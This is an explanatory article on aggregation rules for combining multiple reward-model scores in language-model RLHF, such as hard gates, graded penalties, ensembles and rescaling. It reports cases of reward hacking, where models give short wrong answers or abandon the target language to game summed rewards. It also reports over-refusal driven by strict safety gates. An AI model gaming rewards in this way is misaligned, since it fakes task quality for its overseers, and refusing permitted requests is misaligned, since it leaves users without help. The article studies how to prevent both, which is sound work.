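# Hard Rejection and Graded Penalties When Several Reward Models Judge a Language Model's Outputs

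## What is being combined, and the main rules for combining it

Reinforcement learning from feedback trains a language model on scores instead of on texts to imitate. The model writes an output, something else scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply it late in training, once a model can predict text and follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, accurate or safe.

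One score rarely covers everything a developer wants. An answer may get one score for helpfulness and another for safety, or five separate models may each estimate its overall quality. The training algorithm needs a single number per output, so a formula called the aggregation rule combines the scores. Under hard rejection, also called a gate, a single score below a threshold is enough to reject the output, whatever its other scores are. Under a graded penalty, a poor score lowers the reward, and a worse score lowers it more. The choice affects how the trained model handles requests near the edge of what is safe, and which shortcuts earn reward during training.

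### From scores to behaviour

A prompt x is the text a language model receives. The policy is the language model viewed as a probability distribution that gives each possible output y a probability π(y | x). A reward model assigns each prompt-output pair a score r(x, y).

Most reward models learn from comparisons, since people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a user who asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred that. Training on many such pairs fits the scores to the Bradley–Terry formula:

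P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score for a prompt would not change these probabilities. A raw score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, which causes problems when scores from two reward models are added. Other scores come from language-model judges, which check an output against a rubric (a list of written criteria, usually with weights), or from programs that check a final answer.

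Training then looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty. It charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the price. The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

So the best policy reweights the reference model's probabilities rather than switching entirely to the top-scoring output. If the reference model is equally likely to write two outputs, one of them scores 0.1 higher, and β is 0.05, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring one e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other. Real algorithms fall short of this optimum, though the formula still shows the direction in which a reward shifts the policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured the gap on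 a safety task and a summarisation task. They found it substantial for GRPO, a popular algorithm that reinforces whichever of several sampled outputs score above their group's average.

### Reward hacking and over-refusal

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it stands for. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) adopts a formal definition: a measured reward is hackable if some change of policy raises its average while lowering the average of the true reward. In one of the paper's examples, a model rewarded only for correct answers used 205 tokens (word fragments) to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, and correctly answered 4. The same kind of model, trained with an added bonus for brevity, used eight tokens and incorrectly answered 1.

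*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects such failures to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper lists padded answers, agreement with whatever the user believes, and made-up reasoning among the common forms. Much of the danger comes from the exponential in the optimal policy. If a reward model overrates one output by 0.2, the optimal policy writes that output about 7 times as often as it should, relative to a correctly scored one, when β is 0.1, and about 55 times as often when β is 0.05. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the true reward lost to errors in the measured reward grows exponentially with the size of the errors and with 1/β. A larger β protects against these errors, but the policy then also learns less from whatever the reward model gets right.

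Over-refusal is declining requests that the model could have answered safely. The standard example, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses, is "How to kill a python process", a harmless programming question that shares words with a violent one. Tests for over-refusal have mostly used prompts like this, which are plainly safe once read properly. *Blind Refusal* (2026) objects that this definition is narrow and leaves out requests that are neither plainly safe nor plainly wrong to help with. The aggregation rule matters most for those requests. A bare refusal is easy to write and almost always gets full marks for safety, so a model can easily score well by refusing when the reward gives safety a lot of weight.

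### One quality, or several requirements

Two quite different situations produce a list of scores.

In an ensemble, all the reward models estimate the same quality. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data and varied only the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. If four such models give an answer 0.8 and the fifth gives it 0.3, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement signals uncertainty, so it makes sense to average the scores or to lean towards the low one as a precaution. But averaging does not remove a shared error, a mistake that all the models make on the same output. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average approaches the one that the models' expected score would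 produce, with a gap shrinking like 1/√n for n models, and that expected score still contains any shared error.

In the other situation, the reward models measure different requirements. If an answer scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.45 for safety, both scores may be correct. Averaging them then sets how much safety a developer will give up for more helpfulness, rather than reducing noise. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) treat this as a separate problem, where the goal is an output that is good on every property at once, both helpful and harmless.

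A rule that suits models scoring the same quality may not make sense for models scoring different qualities. Subtracting a penalty for variance between scores is reasonable in an ensemble, but applied to helpfulness and safety scores, it would penalize an answer for being much safer than it is helpful. Many real systems include both cases, with, say, three safety models and two helpfulness models. It is better to pool the scores within each quality before combining the results, because a minimum over all five would treat a noisy score from one safety model the same way as a low score for a truly unhelpful answer.

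### The rules

In the table, r₁ to r_k are the scores for one output, h is helpfulness, s is safety, τ is a threshold and λ sets the size of a penalty.

| Rule | Formula | Effect of one low score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (r₁ + … + r_k)/k | Lowers the reward by 1/k of the shortfall |
| Weighted sum | w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k | Lowers the reward by its weight times the shortfall |
| Worst-case rule | min(r₁, …, r_k) | Sets the reward by itself |
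| Variance penalty | average − λ · variance | Lowers the average and adds a charge for disagreement |
| Product rule | r₁ × … × r_k, scores from 0 to 1 | Scales down the credit for everything else |
| Graded penalty | h − λ · max(0, τ − s) | Costs λ for each point below τ |
| Gate | h if s ≥ τ, otherwise a fixed low value such as 0 | Below τ, wipes out all other credit |

Coste and colleagues tried three rules on their ensembles. They took the average score, took the minimum (the worst-case rule), or subtracted λ times the variance from the average (the variance penalty). For the scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, the average is 0.70 and the minimum is 0.30. The variance is 0.04, so with λ at 0.5 the variance penalty gives 0.68. The penalty is small partly because of λ and partly because all the scores lie between 0 and 1, which keeps their variance small.

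The remaining rules are used mostly where requirements differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests the graded penalty with a large λ as a safer alternative to a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety. Similar penalties are also used for less critical requirements, as in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe that subtracts reward in proportion to an answer's length. OpenAI adopted the product rule for the safety training of GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the formula as r = h · s, where s is 0 for severe violations of the safety policy, 1 for full compliance and an intermediate value for minor or borderline violations.

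### A question about household chemicals

Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and why. A worried parent might ask this, and so might someone who wants to hurt people. Consider four possible answers, with scores invented for the illustration:

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s |
|---|---|---|
| A: full detail, including how the reaction works best | 0.95 | 0.45 |
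| B: bounded answer, with what to keep apart and what to do after an accident, but no procedure | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C: refusal that points to product labels and a poison helpline | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| D: bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.00 |

These roughly match the kinds of response Yuan and colleagues distinguish. C scores above D because Yuan and colleagues also count indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining and a useful alternative, as helpfulness. Some evidence suggests that people like type B answers. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 users judged 3,840 responses and preferred partial compliance (general information without actionable specifics), whatever the reason behind the request. The reward models tested in the same study tended to score refusals higher.

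Applying the rules to the four answers gives:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.53 | B |
| Weights 0.7 on h, 0.3 on s | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.34 | A |
| Product | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.05 | B |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 | B |
| Graded penalty, τ = 0.9, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | B |
| Graded penalty, τ = 0.9, λ = 10 | −3.55 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | C |
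| Safety gate at 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 | B |
| Safety gate at 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | C |

Most of the rules select B, but the result depends as much on the parameters as on the form of the rule. The weighted sum ranks A above B when the weight on helpfulness is above about 0.58, and C above B when that weight is below a third. Raising the gate's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the selected output from a bounded answer to a refusal.

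D never earns the highest reward, because C is just as safe and more helpful. Under the stricter gate, however, the bare refusal (D) earns 0.05 and the bounded answer (B) earns nothing. A policy that rarely writes answers like C would therefore learn to prefer D to B, which is over-refusal. Under the looser gate, A misses the threshold by only 0.05, so a little noise in the safety score would let it through with the highest reward of all.

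### Compensation

Answer A wins under the 0.7 weighting through compensation, where a high score on one requirement makes up for a low score on another. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, one point of helpfulness offsets about 2.3 points of safety, however low the safety score is. A would still beat B if A's safety score fell to 0.22.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give an example using Bradley–Terry scores. One response has a 90% chance of beating a reference answer on each of two properties. Another has a 99% chance on one property and only 45% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, so training on the sum does not favour the response that is good at both. Multiplying the probabilities separates them clearly, giving 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second.

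During training, models tend to make up for low scores on some rewards by scoring highly on whichever are easiest. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward for AI agents in which correctness was only one term of a sum, so the model earned credit for citing evidence whether or not its answer was correct. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on maths problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, out of a possible 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. No individual reward was faulty, but short, well-formatted wrong answers scored well in total.

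Compensation is appropriate when a developer would accept plainer prose for a more accurate answer, and the weights in a weighted sum make that trade explicit. It is unsuitable for requirements that other merits cannot replace. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example from medical advice, where a rubric that adds up points can give a correct decision about whether a patient needs urgent care the same score as a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce. Economists met a milder form of the problem in the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* recounts that the index moved from an arithmetic to a geometric mean (a root of the product) so that the three would no longer count as perfect substitutes.

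How much a rule limits compensation can be measured before any training. *FACES* (2026) applied several rules to the same set of emotional-support responses. Responses with strong scores on the cognitive dimensions but a weak support strategy or final reply received 103.4% of the average reward under a linear sum and 27.6% under a gated rule.

### Between graded and hard

Hard rejection and graded penalties are the two ends of a range. In the example, the graded penalty ranks B first when λ is 1 and C first when λ is 10. A gate at 0.9 also ranks C first, but it scores A and B at zero, while the penalty with λ at 10 still ranks B above A. The product rule is in between because it reduces the reward smoothly as safety falls but gives no reward when safety is 0.

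Several published rules are designed to fall between hard rejection and graded penalties. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) combines its strict requirements, which include factual consistency, through a smoothed geometric mean that it calls a "soft-AND gate". Any score near zero lowers the reward sharply, but without a sudden jump. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts a rubric into two to five groups, gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it is met, and then adds up the groups, so a high score can compensate for a failure between groups but not within one. Li and colleagues gate in the opposite direction from a safety check, giving a bonus for brevity only when the answer is correct. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% for the plain sum, and its answers were still 44%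 shorter than after training on correctness alone.

Ensembles have a range of their own. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the average and the worst-case rule are the two limits of one formula:

−κ · log(average of exp(−rᵢ/κ))

A large κ gives the average and a κ near zero gives the minimum. For the five scores used earlier (four of 0.8 and one of 0.3), the result is 0.68 at κ = 1, 0.46 at κ = 0.1 and 0.32 at κ = 0.01.

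A rule's position on the range affects the margin between outputs even when it doesn't change which one wins. Equal weights, the product and the gate at 0.5 all put B ahead of A. With β = 0.05 and a reference model that is equally likely to write either, the optimal policy writes B about 2.7 times as often as A under equal weights, 14 times as often under the product and 1.2 million times as often under the gate. GRPO changes these margins because it rescales the rewards within each group of sampled outputs. The comparison also assumes that 0.1 of helpfulness and 0.1 of safety mean the same thing, which is seldom true when the scores come from separate models. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found that even a single judge separates good from bad answers by much wider margins on some criteria than on others, so equal weights do not give the criteria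 equal influence.

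## Putting the scores on a common scale

A reward model trained on comparisons gives scores with an arbitrary zero and unit. Both matter when a formula combines those scores with another model's, but they matter little when the model is used alone, since a developer can tune β to suit it.

### An arbitrary zero

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding an arbitrary offset C(x) to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt x doesn't change the preferences it predicts. Two reward models can therefore predict the same preferences for every comparison while their scores differ by 2 points on one prompt and by 9 on the next.

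Adding a constant to one model's scores does not change how a weighted sum orders outputs for the same prompt, or the gaps between them, because every output's total changes by the same amount. It can change the result of rules that compare scores with each other or with a fixed number. Suppose answer P scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and answer Q scores 1 and 3. The worst-case rule picks Q, whose minimum is 1. Adding 5 to both safety scores changes none of the safety model's predictions, but it raises P's minimum to 2 and leaves Q's at 1, so the rule now picks P. A safety gate at 1 would also reject P before the shift and accept it afterwards.

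*Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the minimum and the median across reward models are meaningless if the models have different offsets. It adds a small term to the reward-model training objective that penalises the squared sum of the two scores in each preference pair, which pulls the scores towards zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a similar term for an ensemble, so that disagreement between its members reflects uncertainty rather than drift. A developer who cannot retrain the models can subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, which cancels C(x).

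Subtraction can also discard useful information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. Selecting by raw scores from six released reward models gave average human helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score on separately generated answers lowered those ratings by 0.07 to 0.33, because the offsets had carried some information about which prompts had good answers available. Centring therefore needs care when choosing training data across prompts, but this result is no objection to using it when outputs to one prompt compete with each other.

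### Spread and influence

Units do affect a plain sum. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that under GRPO, if the rewards are uncorrelated and the sampled groups are large, each reward's correlation with the training signal equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

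Their translation experiment produced a failure of this kind. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with a reward that added a readability score to an accuracy score. Readability varied more and dominated the reward. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One simplified English sentence earned 0.99 for readability. A language-model judge chose the trained model's output over the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When Ichihara and colleagues divided each reward by its own standard deviation within the sampled group, the figure rose to 68.8%. Both scores already ran roughly from 0 to 1, so rescaling them to a shared range would not have prevented the failure.

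### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues start from what the combined reward is for. Suppose each output either is or is not "good", and the goal is a policy that writes what the reference model would write, given that the result is good. Bayes' rule turns that goal into a formula, with the exponent 1/β added to control its strength:

π_target(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

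The optimal policy for a reward u multiplies π_ref by exp(u(x, y)/β) instead, so the two match when u = log P(good | x, y). What remains is to define "good", and Wang and colleagues count an output as good if it would beat a chosen reference output. The Bradley–Terry formula gives that probability directly, so

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

where r_ref(x) is the reference output's score. The subtraction removes the arbitrary offset, and the result is a log probability, which means the same thing for every reward model. With several requirements, the chance of being good on all of them is the product of the separate chances, provided the judgements are independent once the prompt and output are fixed. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

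u(x, y) = log σ(r₁ − r₁_ref) + … + log σ(r_k − r_k_ref)

Take two outputs with scores measured from the reference value:

| Scores above reference | Raw sum | Chance of being good on each | Chance on both | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −1 | 3 | 98% and 27% | 26% | −1.33 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 73% and 73% | 53% | −0.63 |

The lopsided output has the higher raw sum, but the balanced output has the higher sum after the transformation. With β = 1 and a reference model that is equally likely to write either, the optimal policy writes the lopsided output 2.7 times as often as the balanced one under the raw sum. After the transformation, it writes the balanced output twice as often as the lopsided one.

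The reversal comes from the shape of the curve. Well above the reference value, log σ is nearly flat at zero, so raising the score further adds almost nothing to the reward. Well below it, each one-point drop in the score lowers the reward by about one point. The transformation therefore acts much like a graded penalty with a smooth corner at the reference value. It also limits the influence of very high scores, where reward models are least reliable. At β = 1, raising an output's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the output about 10 times as likely under raw scores but only 1.01 times as likely after the transformation.

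Below the reference, a higher score can still partly offset a lower one. Scores of −5 and 0 give −5.70, and scores of −3 and −3 give −6.10, so the output with one severe failure still ranks higher. The independence assumption also matters in practice, because two near-identical safety models would penalize the same flaw twice. This is another reason to pool models that measure the same quality before combining different qualities.

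The reference value sets how much each property counts, as weights do in an ordinary sum. Lowering it for helpfulness makes helpfulness easy to satisfy, so training concentrates on harmlessness. If the reference value is too low, the reward flattens before the policy has learned much. If it is too high, every output falls on the straight part of the curve and the transformation has almost no effect. When training on one property at a time, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness, and the 85th percentile of scores among the starting model's answers for helpfulness.

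### How it performed

In the original test, from 2024, Wang and colleagues trained two reward models of 220 million parameters, one on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and one on its harmlessness comparisons, and used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. An output counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better at every distance from the starting model.

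The gains suggest that the transformation helped in two ways. Close to the starting model, where there is little reward hacking, the advantage probably came from favouring outputs that did well on both properties. Further away, the raw sum's results got worse and the gap widened. In the single-property runs, raw rewards also encouraged shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a therapist, and the transformation reduced both. Neither centring nor the log-sigmoid helped by itself. The main weakness of the test is that the evaluating model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share some of their mistakes.

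A later test gave a less favourable result. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on a single reward with PPO, an algorithm that also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. They then measured how often the result beat the starting model, with a correction for length:

| Reward | Win rate |
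|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.10% |
| Score standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.56% |
| Score rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 66.98% |
| Plain sigmoid of the centred score | 70.81% |

The log-sigmoid avoided a complete collapse but left the model slightly worse than before training. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded because very large ones destabilise the critic. The log-sigmoid is bounded above but not below. Shaping the reward mattered less under GRPO, which has no critic.

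These results weaken the case for the transformation as a defence against reward hacking, but they do not cover its use for combining requirements. In that use, a floor on the reward would let a very unsafe answer earn nearly the same as a fairly unsafe one. Under the plain sigmoid, an answer that falls from 4 points below the safety reference to 6 points below loses only 0.016 of reward, against about 2 under the log-sigmoid.

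### Reward gain imbalance

A shared judge does not guarantee a shared unit, because it separates good answers from bad by wider margins on some criteria than on others. Fan and colleagues worked out how this affects rankings. Their judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the score is the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no". They define a criterion's reward gain as

Δ_k = average score when outputs meet criterion k − average score when they do not

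A criterion with weight w_k and gain Δ_k has an effective weight of w_k · Δ_k. With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains measured on PointRubric averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. PointRubric is a dataset from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) with a label for whether each response meets each criterion.

For K equally weighted criteria, the difference in reward between outputs i and j splits exactly into three parts:

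R_i − R_j = B + G + E

B, the base signal, is the average gain times the difference in the number of criteria met, divided by K. G is the part due to unequal gains. It is positive when the output that meets more criteria also meets the ones with larger gains. E is the remainder, which comes from how far each score lies from the judge's usual score for a met or unmet criterion.

Suppose the first answer meets criteria 2 and 3, and the second meets only criterion 1, on which the judge is far more emphatic:

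| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | −15 | 5 | 5 | −1.67 |
| Second answer | 15 | −5 | −5 | 1.67 |

The gains are 30, 10 and 10. B is 5.56 in favour of the first answer, G is −8.89 and E is zero, so the worse answer scores 3.33 higher even though the judge made no mistakes. The same thing happens in real data. On PointRubric, Mistral-7B's scores put 99.00% of pairs in the right order when G was positive and 86.44% when it was negative.

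Shifting and rescaling each criterion so that unmet responses average 0 and met ones average 1 can make the ranking worse. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have, the share of response groups in the fully correct order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on a second dataset, RubricHub-6, it fell from 36.99% to 21.95%. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion along with the signal. If two criteria each have noise of 3 points and their gains are 30 and 6, rescaling leaves them with noise of 0.1 and 0.5, so the criterion that the judge could barely assess adds more noise to the total.

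### What pass or fail throws away

Turning each score into a pass or a fail also removes most differences in emphasis, but it did far more damage. Mistral-7B's share of fully correct orders on PointRubric dropped from 75.30% to 31.41%. Counting passes would rank every response correctly if the judge were always right, but real judges make mistakes, and a pass or fail verdict hides how close each mistake was. Suppose an answer meets all three criteria, but the judge gives it −0.2 on the last one, just below zero. Another answer meets the first two but clearly fails the last, and gets −15 on it. Both count as two passes out of three, even though their original scores on that criterion differ by almost 15 points.

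The size of the loss depends on the judge and the purpose. This measure is harsh because it counts ties as errors. With Qwen3.6-27B, the share of fully correct orders fell from 84.89% to 62.83%, but the top-scoring response was still among the best 95.04% of the time, compared with 96.16% for raw scores. Using the judge's probability of "yes" instead of its verdict avoids most of the loss. Mistral-7B scored 74.58% with probabilities, even though 94% of them were above 0.98 or below 0.02, because tiny differences were enough to break ties.

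*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) recovers some information from the verdicts themselves. It uses a model from exam scoring that gives each criterion a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. The reward is the overall quality that best explains a response's pattern of passes and fails, so two responses with equal totals can earn different rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and one training run per method, this reward raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over a weighted total. The method assumes that every criterion reflects one shared quality, so it suits a rubric for, say, scientific accuracy better than one that mixes helpfulness with safety.

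### Clipping the extremes

Fan and colleagues' own remedy, Dual-Center Clipping, leaves the imbalance in place and caps it. For each prompt, it gathers the scores of all sampled outputs on all criteria and splits them into a low cluster and a high cluster, choosing the split with the smallest total distance to the two cluster medians. Those medians, c₋ and c₊, become the limits:

clipped score = min(c₊, max(c₋, score))

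The reward is the average of the clipped scores. In the example above, the medians are −5 and 5. Clipping turns the first answer's scores into −5, 5 and 5 and the second's into 5, −5 and −5, so the first answer now wins because its reward is 3.33 higher. The method needs no labels, and because scores between the limits keep their exact values, it avoids most of the ties that pass-or-fail scoring creates.

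| Judge and dataset | Raw | Pass or fail | Probability | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30% | 31.41% | 74.58% | 77.22% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 2.30% | 13.45% | 16.11% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89% | 62.83% | 85.13% | 85.37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 17.17% | 36.11% | 42.12% |

Most of these gains over raw scores are small, and on PointRubric's separate test set, raw scores from Qwen3.6-27B did slightly better than clipped ones (81.57% versus 81.00%). The training results are stronger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks, with three random seeds per method. The model's average on WritingBench, which is scored out of 100, rose from 43.32 to 45.83 with raw scores, 48.53 with probabilities and 52.24 with clipping.

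Nearly all the ranking benefit comes from the upper limit. Clipping only from above ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 with both limits. This matters for safety because the lower limit also restricts how far a terrible score can lower the average. The method measures success by the number of criteria met, which weights all criteria equally. A developer with one critical requirement would do better to keep it out of the clipped average and apply a separate rule to it.

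### Weighting by reliability

Clipping treats all criteria alike, but some deserve more trust than others. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to judge reliability without labels. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate responses on ten safety rules. The responses came from about 70,000 pairs in which people had marked the better one. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of its ratings, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of responses given each rating. Entropy is low when a few ratings dominate and highest when all are equally common.

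Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with the human choices. The correlation was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. ENCORE therefore sets the weights by

w_k = exp(−H_k/T) / Σ_j exp(−H_j/T)

with T = 2 by default. Rules with entropies of 0.5 and 2.0 would get weights of 0.68 and 0.32. A very large T gives equal weights, and a T near zero gives nearly everything to the rule with the lowest entropy.

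On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, ENCORE scored 88.5%, against 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a trained network. Most of the gain came from requests that a model should decline. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, accuracy rose only from 70.4% to 72.4%, although with another base model it rose from 42% to 68.8%. These figures are all for reward models, and Li and colleagues did not use the result to train a policy.

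Entropy is an indirect measure of reliability. A rule that gives every response full marks has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, even though it doesn't distinguish between responses. A rule could also spread its ratings evenly, and so have high entropy, while still ranking every response correctly. Other methods do almost the opposite. Yazdani and colleagues describe DIVA, which gives more weight to criteria whose scores vary more across responses, and Yuan, Fan and colleagues shift weight during training towards rewards that lag, fluctuate or have stopped improving. A spread of scores can come from real differences between responses or from an inconsistent judge, and a developer needs some labelled examples to tell which.

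Reliability is also different from importance. Entropy weighting would reduce the influence of the rule that a judge rates least consistently, even if that rule covers the most serious harm.

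## Pooling several reward models that estimate the same quality

Once reward models that estimate the same quality share a scale, a developer has to choose how to pool their scores. Suppose ten reward models score an answer, with eight giving it +1 and two giving it −1. The average is 0.6, the median is +1 and the minimum is −1. The best choice depends on whether the two low scores are noise or reflect a real fault that the other eight missed.

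### What each rule assumes

Each model's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Averaging the scores works well when the errors are independent and as often positive as negative, because they then mostly cancel. It gives little protection against one badly mistaken model. If nine models score a poor answer at 0 and the tenth scores it at 10, the average is 1, which beats an answer that all ten score at 0.9.

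The median ignores isolated extremes but fails once more than half of the models make the same mistake. Coste and colleagues point out that the minimum prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. However, one model can also block a good answer by underrating it. The minimum also falls as the ensemble grows. With independent, normally distributed errors, it is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true quality for five models and 1.54 below for ten. If some answers are harder to score than others, the minimum therefore favours those that are easier to score, and more strongly in a larger ensemble.

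The variance penalty assumes that the average is too high where the reward models disagree. This is plausible during training, because the policy moves towards answers with a high average, including those that only one or two reward models overrate.

### Two experiments from 2023

Coste and colleagues tested these ideas with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judgement. They used it to label the better of two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the labels. They also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time.

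They optimised against the ensembles in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, with n up to 12,500, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the policy. The second was training a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO.

In best-of-n sampling with reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% over single reward models when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when some were flipped. But with flipped labels, selecting by the ensemble's average score led to overoptimisation. Past some point, the average kept rising while the true score fell. Using the minimum score or a variance penalty avoided this.

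Under PPO, those two rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed β = 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain the difference. With flipped labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average, but only by about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. Ensembles of four or five members did about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

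The design left out an important kind of error, which is bias toward a particular style of answer. The large reward model defined the truth, so if it overrated long answers, then long answers counted as better. The random label flips did not add this kind of error either, because they do not favour any style.

In *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences and varied how the ensemble's members differed. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch that differed only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model, as those of Coste and colleagues did.

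The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they diverged when choosing among many new outputs. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they agreed 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% of the time if they did not. The next table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting model, according to a larger reward model:

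| Largest reward models, best of 64 | Average | Average minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Shared pretraining, different fine-tuning | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 86.8% |

A single reward model reached 85.3%. Diversity in pretraining helped more than any change of pooling rule, and taking the minimum score was never the best rule at this size. With the smallest reward models, the more cautious rules did slightly better than averaging, perhaps because those models' scores were noisier.

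The differences were much larger in reinforcement learning. These are the scores that the larger reward model gave to dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models, with ensembles pooled by averaging:

| KL penalty β | Single reward model | Shared pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

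At a β of 0.1, the ensembles made almost no difference. As β fell, the single reward model failed first, but even the most diverse ensemble did worse at 0.025 than at 0.05. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, so it could make some of the same mistakes. A separate language model not trained on those data detected more reward hacking.

### One formula for the three rules

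These experiments do not show why λ should be 0.1 rather than 10, or when the minimum is too cautious. Hahami and colleagues' formula linking the average to the minimum helps with both questions.

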